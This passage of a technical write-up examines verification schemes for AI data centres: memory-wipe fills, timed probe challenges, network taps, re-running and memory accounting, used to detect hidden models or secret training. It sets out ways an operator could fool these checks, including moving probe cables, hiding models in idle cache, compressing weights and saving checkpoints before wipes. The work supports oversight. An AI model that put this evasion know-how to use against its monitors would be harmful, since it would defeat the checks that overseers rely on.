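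Amodo Design does not report running this on a GB200. The GB200's CPUs are Nvidia's own Arm-based design, and its GPUs are a generation newer than the H200, so both hashing speeds could be quite different. These figures have also been corrected, because the original post left out part of the requirement that the prover store only labels that are hard to rebuild. That omission makes a wipe look faster than it is, since it lets the prover skip some of the scaffolding.

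The 43-minute estimate also implies that a cheater could use a lot of computing power. If a tray has 1.7 terabytes of fast memory, an equal share of the rack's 30, it must compute about 10 billion hashes per second to finish in that time. That is 10 million per millisecond, so the budget of 40,900 can only describe one thread working alone. The extra threads shouldn't help a cheater work through a single path faster, but Bursuc and colleagues' theorem counts parallel hashes too, so a γ of 65,536 doesn't satisfy it as written.

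Even 43 minutes may be too slow for some purposes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists wiping memory every few minutes as one measure that could substantially slow training, but its author knew of no working demonstration.

### Why the disks take so long

samdorey also tried filling a 1-terabyte SSD with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. It reached that speed at first, but after about 12 GiB it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. The average over the whole terabyte was 160 MiB per second, and the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill.

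Many SSDs have a small area that accepts data quickly, about 30 gigabytes on most 1-terabyte drives according to samdorey. In everyday use, the drive can move data out of this area between bursts of writing. A wipe writes without pausing, so the fast area fills up and the drive must then write at the speed of its slower flash.

At the same average speed, 15 terabytes would take a little over 24 hours. That may be too long an estimate for a data centre, because it assumes that the server writes to its drives one after another. Fifteen 1-terabyte drives filled in parallel could all finish in an hour and 35 minutes. Data-centre SSDs also tend to sustain their write speed better than consumer ones. If a drive could sustain 4,000 megabytes per second, 15 terabytes would take just over an hour.

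The hashing would then become the bottleneck. Fifteen terabytes is about nine times the fast memory in a GB200 tray. At the speed implied by the 43-minute estimate, one tray would need more than six hours to compute the fill for all of it. samdorey plans to test writing to disks in parallel, and to use the GPU for the disks' hashes if hashing becomes too slow. The disks' current fill relies on the CPU's hash, so switching to the GPU would require a hash that suits it and a γ chosen to match.

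Splitting the fill into chunks also helps with the drives. The processor can finish a 2-megabyte chunk in memory and write it to the drive once. If one graph covered the whole drive, a prover computing it in place would overwrite each location more than 2,000 times, which would be extremely slow and wear out the flash.

The table separates what Amodo Design measured from what samdorey calculated.

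| Task | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the RAM and SSD of a Raspberry Pi 5 | Not given | Measured |
| Filling 130 GiB using one graph | About 61 hours | Calculated from a measured hash speed |
| Filling the DRAM and HBM of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on the H200 machine |
| Filling one 1 TB SSD | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Filling 15 TB of SSDs | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the single SSD |
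| Sending 500 TB to a rack | 2 to 3 hours | Calculated from the link speed |

### Asking the questions

Once the memory is full, the verifier can start asking for random labels. samdorey does not yet give a time for this phase. Asking the 92,100 questions for a gap of 0.005% one at a time would take 92 seconds if every reply used the full millisecond, or about 0.2 seconds if each reply came from DRAM in 2 µs.

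Working out the right answers takes the verifier much longer. Recomputing the chunk behind a single label takes about 36 million hashes, and in a rack with millions of chunks, almost every question falls in a different chunk. The last column below assumes the verifier has 32 processor threads, each computing 40.9 million hashes per second.

| Smallest gap to detect | Questions | Time to ask at 1 ms each | Time to compute the answers |
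|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 0.5 s | 13 s |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 4.6 s | 2 minutes |
| 0.005% | 92,100 | 92 s | 42 minutes |

The verifier can avoid adding those 42 minutes to the wipe. As samdorey suggests, it can pick the positions and compute the answers before the wipe or while the prover is filling its memory, as long as it keeps them secret. It could also record the replies and check them afterwards. The server could then go back to work sooner, but the verifier might not learn that the prover had cheated until the hidden data was already in use.

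Asking several questions about each chunk would reduce computation but make cheating easier. If the verifier asked for ten labels from each of 9,210 chunks, it would ask the same number of questions with a tenth of the hashing. But because it would check too few chunks, it would have only a 37% chance of catching a prover that deleted whole chunks amounting to 0.005% of the fill.

Checking is much quicker if the verifier sends the fill, because it can regenerate each block from its secret seed with one hash. A single thread could then compute all 92,100 answers in a few milliseconds.

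## Where would the checking device sit, and can the machine keep working?

The probe, the device that sends the questions and times the replies, could be anywhere from another country to a slot inside the server. A closer probe times replies more precisely, but the verifier needs more probes, and the prover has to let an opponent's hardware nearer to its secrets.

### Choosing a position

A probe outside the data centre needs no installation, but its questions cross the internet and the prover's own network, where delays can vary by milliseconds. It could still run a bandwidth test in which data from the wrong place arrives seconds late, but it couldn't catch a prover that forwards questions to another building. For memory-printing, Jakobsson and Johansson preferred to time a device from its SIM card because network delays varied too much, according to Cankaya.

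A verifier that already uses network taps could adapt them for memory challenges. Cankaya suggests that a tap could ask the questions itself, or sit between a separate probe and the servers and hash the exchange like any other traffic. But a tap may be too far from the servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places its taps near the entrance to the data centre, before the network branches out to the servers. To tell neighbouring servers apart, the probe would have to move to each server's own network port.

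Their tap also deliberately changes packet timing so that nobody can hide messages in it. A probe on the far side of the tap would mostly measure these added delays. The probe therefore has to sit on the server's side and determine there whether each reply is late. It could then report a single bit per question, which the prover could check with its own clock and a copy of the signal.

A verifier that only needs to know what a group of GPUs stores together could use one probe for each NVLink-connected group. Getting finer detail requires a probe inside every server, where timing over PCIe is steadiest. But a card in a PCIe slot can often read the server's memory directly unless the owner blocks it, so the prover would worry that the probe could read its model weights.

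The server's built-in security features could replace the extra card, as in the GPU test by Ivanov and colleagues, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip. The workshop summary *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that the verifier would also have to trust how the manufacturer manages its encryption keys.

The table assumes four GPUs per server, 72 per NVLink group and 256 per pod.

| Position of the probe | What it could tell apart | Probes for 100,000 GPUs | Who has to trust what |
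|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the data centre | Large amounts of data in fast or slow storage | 1 | The verifier trusts the prover's network |
| Tap at a pod's entrance | The pod and more distant machines | 391 | Both sides trust the wiring |
| Tap at each server's network port | One server's DRAM and its neighbour's | 25,000 | Both sides trust the wiring |
| One for each NVLink group | One group's memory and another's | 1,389 | Both sides trust the wiring, and the verifier trusts the count of GPUs |
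| Inside each server | Local memory and another server's, with the most precise timing | 25,000 | The prover trusts the card not to copy data, and the verifier trusts that nobody has opened the server |

If spending is limited to 1% of the hardware's price, a probe for one $160,000 server can cost up to $1,600, including installation and guarding. A single probe for a rack of 18 such servers could cost up to $28,800.

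### Disabling or deceiving the probe

A prover would gain little by switching a probe off, because the verifier would notice that the probe's reports had stopped. Cankaya points out that the prover would also have to forge plausible reports that would pass the verifier's later check against the underlying data.

The prover could more simply leave the probe alone and move its cable to a spare server that held all the right data. The probe would then give accurate results about the wrong machine. Cankaya assumes that cables and people are monitored, and only that monitoring can prevent this trick. He suggests that the guards and inspectors come from diverse backgrounds so that they can watch one another.

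The probe needs its own clock too. If it relied on a time signal from the data centre's network, the prover could slow the clock down and gain time for every answer. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough for short questions, since an error of 50 parts per million changes a 2-microsecond measurement by 0.1 nanoseconds.

Cankaya would build the taps from several minimal devices with separate supply chains, and a probe could be built the same way. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, would send the same reply to two devices, one from the verifier and one from a third party. To fake a result, the prover would have to compromise both devices in the same way. Using fixed circuits that run no software in the devices would make this harder still. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides could inspect it under a microscope.

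The devices also have to agree on a question that the prover can't predict. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol when their tap needs random numbers. In such a protocol, each party picks a secret number and publishes its hash, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. If two devices chose positions this way and revealed their numbers only when they asked the question, the prover could predict the position only by compromising both.

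Duplicate devices need a way to alert someone when they disagree. Cankaya leaves open which alarm channel would be secure enough against a state, and how to install and power the taps securely.

### One question to a working server

Suppose a server has four GPUs with 192 gigabytes of HBM each, 768 gigabytes in all. It runs a declared model with 250 billion parameters at two bytes each, which takes 500 gigabytes. Software and working space use 30 gigabytes. Another 200 gigabytes go to the cache, which holds intermediate results from current conversations so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word.

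The weights don't change while the server answers users, so the prover can commit to them beforehand. It has to declare the exact weights in the format it deploys, the type of GPU, the software versions and how the software divides the model among the GPUs. Cankaya asks for the same information so that an auditor can re-run the work exactly. For memory questions, the prover would also supply a Merkle root for the weights on each GPU, arranged as they are in memory. A typical exchange would then go like this:

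1. The probe picks a GPU, one 4-kilobyte block of its weights and a nonce. It sends them to the server and starts its clock.
2. A program on the server reads the block and returns a hash of the nonce followed by the block.
3. The probe marks the reply as on time or late and sends the hash and the mark to the verifier. The prover keeps a copy.
4. The prover adds an entry to its manifest, a record of what it claims its machines were doing. The entry links the reply to the declared model and block.
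5. Later, the verifier selects some replies to check. For each one, the prover puts the block and its Merkle proof into the auditing environment, which recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded reply.

Reading the blocks for a thousand questions per second would take 4 megabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, about a millionth of what a recent GPU has. But the answering program must run all the time, because starting a GPU program for each question takes several times as long as a round trip to another server. Its reads can also be delayed by the model's own, so the verifier has to set a deadline that a busy server can meet, which leaves more time for cheating when the server is quiet.

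Questions about the cache are harder to check because nobody can commit to its entries in advance. An entry stays the same once written, but the server constantly adds entries for new text and deletes those of finished conversations. The auditing environment would have to re-run the conversation up to that point and compare the result.

This works only if the re-run gives exactly the same numbers. Because of rounding, AI chips can get slightly different results when they add numbers in a different order, and the order can depend on how many requests the chip processes together. Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that the prover can make exact re-runs possible by recording such details, without slowing the model down.

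An honest server must also be able to reply that it has just deleted an entry, and a cheater could use the same excuse. The verifier could check such replies against traffic recorded by a network tap, which would show whether the conversation was still going on. Cankaya's list of unsolved problems includes designing a protocol that covers enough kinds of data and lets the prover work mostly as normal.

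To keep the data confidential, the auditing environment in his design contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They process the same inputs and release a result only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the result can be just the hashes they checked. The prover also passes everything sent to the verifier through its own equipment, which removes any signal hidden in the timing or the light. The verifier gets a copy of the output to check that the prover hasn't altered it.

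But a hash doesn't hide data that the verifier can guess. If the prover were running an openly available model, a verifier with its own copy might recognise it from the replies. Exact response times would also reveal how busy the server was, which is another reason for the probe to report only whether a reply was late.

### Accounting for the rest of the memory

Questions about the weights cover 500 of the server's 768 gigabytes. Memory accounting is meant to show what the other 268 are used for, without stopping the server to fill them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a version called proof of memory. The verifier re-runs declared requests to confirm that they produced the recorded outputs, and measures how much memory they need. It then compares that total with the installed memory.

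The post's 95% requirement, which allows an error of at most 5%, comes from its author's assumption that a country could keep about 5% of its computing power in data centres hidden from foreign intelligence. The country could train a model at these secret sites and use its declared servers to generate practice attempts for the model to learn from. Limiting undeclared work on the declared servers to 5% would leave the country little better off than if it used only the secret sites.

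When the example server is busy, weights, software and a full cache take up 730 gigabytes, just over 95% of its memory. The other 38 gigabytes could hold two models with 8 billion parameters each, so passing this test doesn't rule out a hidden model.

Late at night, conversations might fill only 40 of the 200 gigabytes set aside for the cache. Serving software commonly reserves all 200 when it starts. If the verifier counts only the memory that the work needs, it can explain 570 gigabytes, or 74%, and an honest operator fails the check. If it counts everything reserved, the operator passes, but the 160 idle gigabytes could hold a model with 70 billion parameters.

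The verifier could have the server fill the idle part of its memory with random data and ask about that too. The server could drop this data at once when traffic picked up, but would need new random data when traffic fell again. At 50 gigabytes per second, sending 160 gigabytes takes about 3 seconds.

Compression is a bigger problem for the accounting. Storing the 500 gigabytes of weights at 70% of their original size would free 150 gigabytes, nearly 20% of the server's memory, but re-running the declared program would still show that the weights need the full 500 gigabytes.

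Cankaya describes a broader accounting that also compares the processors' activity and memory bandwidth with the text a server produces. Hidden work that fit into spare memory might then show up as missing output. He mentions ongoing research on this, but none has been published.

### How often to check and wipe

Questions about weights don't interrupt the server, so the verifier can ask them all day, but a wipe takes the server out of service. By samdorey's estimate, a wipe takes 43 minutes without disks, so wiping every few minutes is impossible. The table shows the trade-off for longer intervals, measured from the start of one wipe to the start of the next. The last column assumes that traffic into the rack is limited to 100 kilobytes per second, which is close to the minimum for normal use, according to the post.

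| Time between wipes | Working time lost | Data that could enter between wipes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 10% | 2.3 GB |
| 1 day | 3% | 8.4 GB |
| 3 days | 1% | 26 GB |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 60 GB |

If each wipe took 24 hours because of the disks, the verifier could wipe at most once every 10 days to keep the loss to 10%, or once every 100 days to keep it to 1%. The real loss would be somewhat higher in every case because, as samdorey explains, the operator has to load a minimal system before the wipe and reinstall the full one afterwards.

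The post calls for wipes every few minutes to stop a prover from uploading parts of a new model. A 3-gigabyte part takes more than eight hours to upload at 100 kilobytes per second, so a wipe every seven hours would interrupt it. Shorter intervals are necessary only if the prover can use smaller parts, such as the roughly 6 megabytes that can arrive in one minute.

Data can also build up inside the rack without crossing the link. The post cites research in which separate parts of a model trained for about 10,000 GPU-hours each before being merged. A rack with 100 GPUs would finish one part in about four days, so a weekly wipe might not interfere. A daily wipe would destroy the work unless the prover could save it elsewhere first. For a part with 1.5 billion parameters, a full training checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter is 21 gigabytes, which would take 58 hours to send over the link.

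Without the limit on traffic, the prover could send that checkpoint out over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link before a wipe and reload it afterwards, taking under a second each way. Wipes therefore need either slow links or a check on everything that crosses them. samdorey plans to look into partial wipes, which would reduce the lost time by clearing only some of the system each time. The verifier would then have to stop the prover from moving data into the part just cleared.

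### When an honest answer is late

If a probe asks each of 25,000 servers one question per second, it asks more than 2 billion questions a day. Even if only one honest reply in a million is late, 2,160 will be late each day. Inspectors can't visit a server for each one, but if they ignored every late reply, they would excuse a cheater's too.

The pattern of late replies can help identify their cause. A faulty network card should delay replies about every part of a server's memory, while missing data delays only replies about the missing blocks. If the prover fetches those blocks from a neighbour, the extra delay should be close to the 1 to 2 µs round trip. Delays from heavy use should come and go with the traffic. But a clever prover could make deliberate delays look like any of these.

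Repeating the same question gives weak evidence, because the prover may have copied the block into memory after the first attempt. The verifier gets better evidence by immediately asking about other positions on the same server.

Wrong answers can be easier to explain. If a cosmic ray has flipped one bit of a 4-kilobyte block, the hash will be completely different. But the auditing environment can flip each of the block's 32,768 bits in turn and see whether any version gives the recorded hash, which takes well under a second. A match would show that the server had read almost exactly the right block, because a prover without the data couldn't have calculated that hash.

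Testing beforehand can reveal where false alarms come from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a different check, which is meant to recognise a GPU's work from the electric current it draws. Over five days of recording, the check wrongly flagged 5 of 850 stretches of ordinary text generation. All five were the first stretch of a run, so a verifier could treat start-up separately instead of relaxing the whole test. The signal from an idle GPU was less stable.

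Cankaya wants an agreed procedure for investigating alarms, in which each step would reveal more than the last and the process would reliably end by attributing the problem to a fault or to cheating. He doesn't specify the steps or an acceptable rate of false alarms. He cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The verifier's equipment also needs a limit on faults, because a malicious device could leak one bit of secret information each time it failed on purpose.

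### Memory checks beside taps and re-running

A network tap records only the data that passes through it, so it misses a hidden model that sits in memory and sends nothing. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at the edge of the data centre doesn't directly prevent secret work, only the export of its results. A memory challenge tests what the machine holds, but it can't show whether someone is using a permitted model for fraud.

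Taps also keep a record, so a verifier that becomes suspicious a year later can pick old hashes and have the auditing environment examine the data with newer software. A verifier can't use a memory challenge to check what a server's memory held in the past.

Cankaya makes taps the default because a memory probe must sit much closer to what it monitors, which makes it more complex and expensive to install. He treats memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence. They would be most useful where taps and re-running leave gaps. According to the post on slowing AI training, current re-running prototypes leave 1% of outputs unexplained, and that share would have to fall below 0.01% for re-running to slow training substantially by itself. At an output rate of 100 kilobytes per second, a 1% gap lets out 86 megabytes of hidden data per day. If memory checks left no room for an undeclared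 model, the prover would have much less to send.

Some proposals try to rule out secret training without examining memory contents. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* studies limits on the connections between machines. Training usually needs far more communication than answering users, so the verifier can check the volume of traffic without reading its content. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property called compartmentalization, which it argues is present in ordinary use of a model but impossible in frontier training.

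Amodo Design is working on both approaches to evidence. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Memory wipes are a separate line of work.
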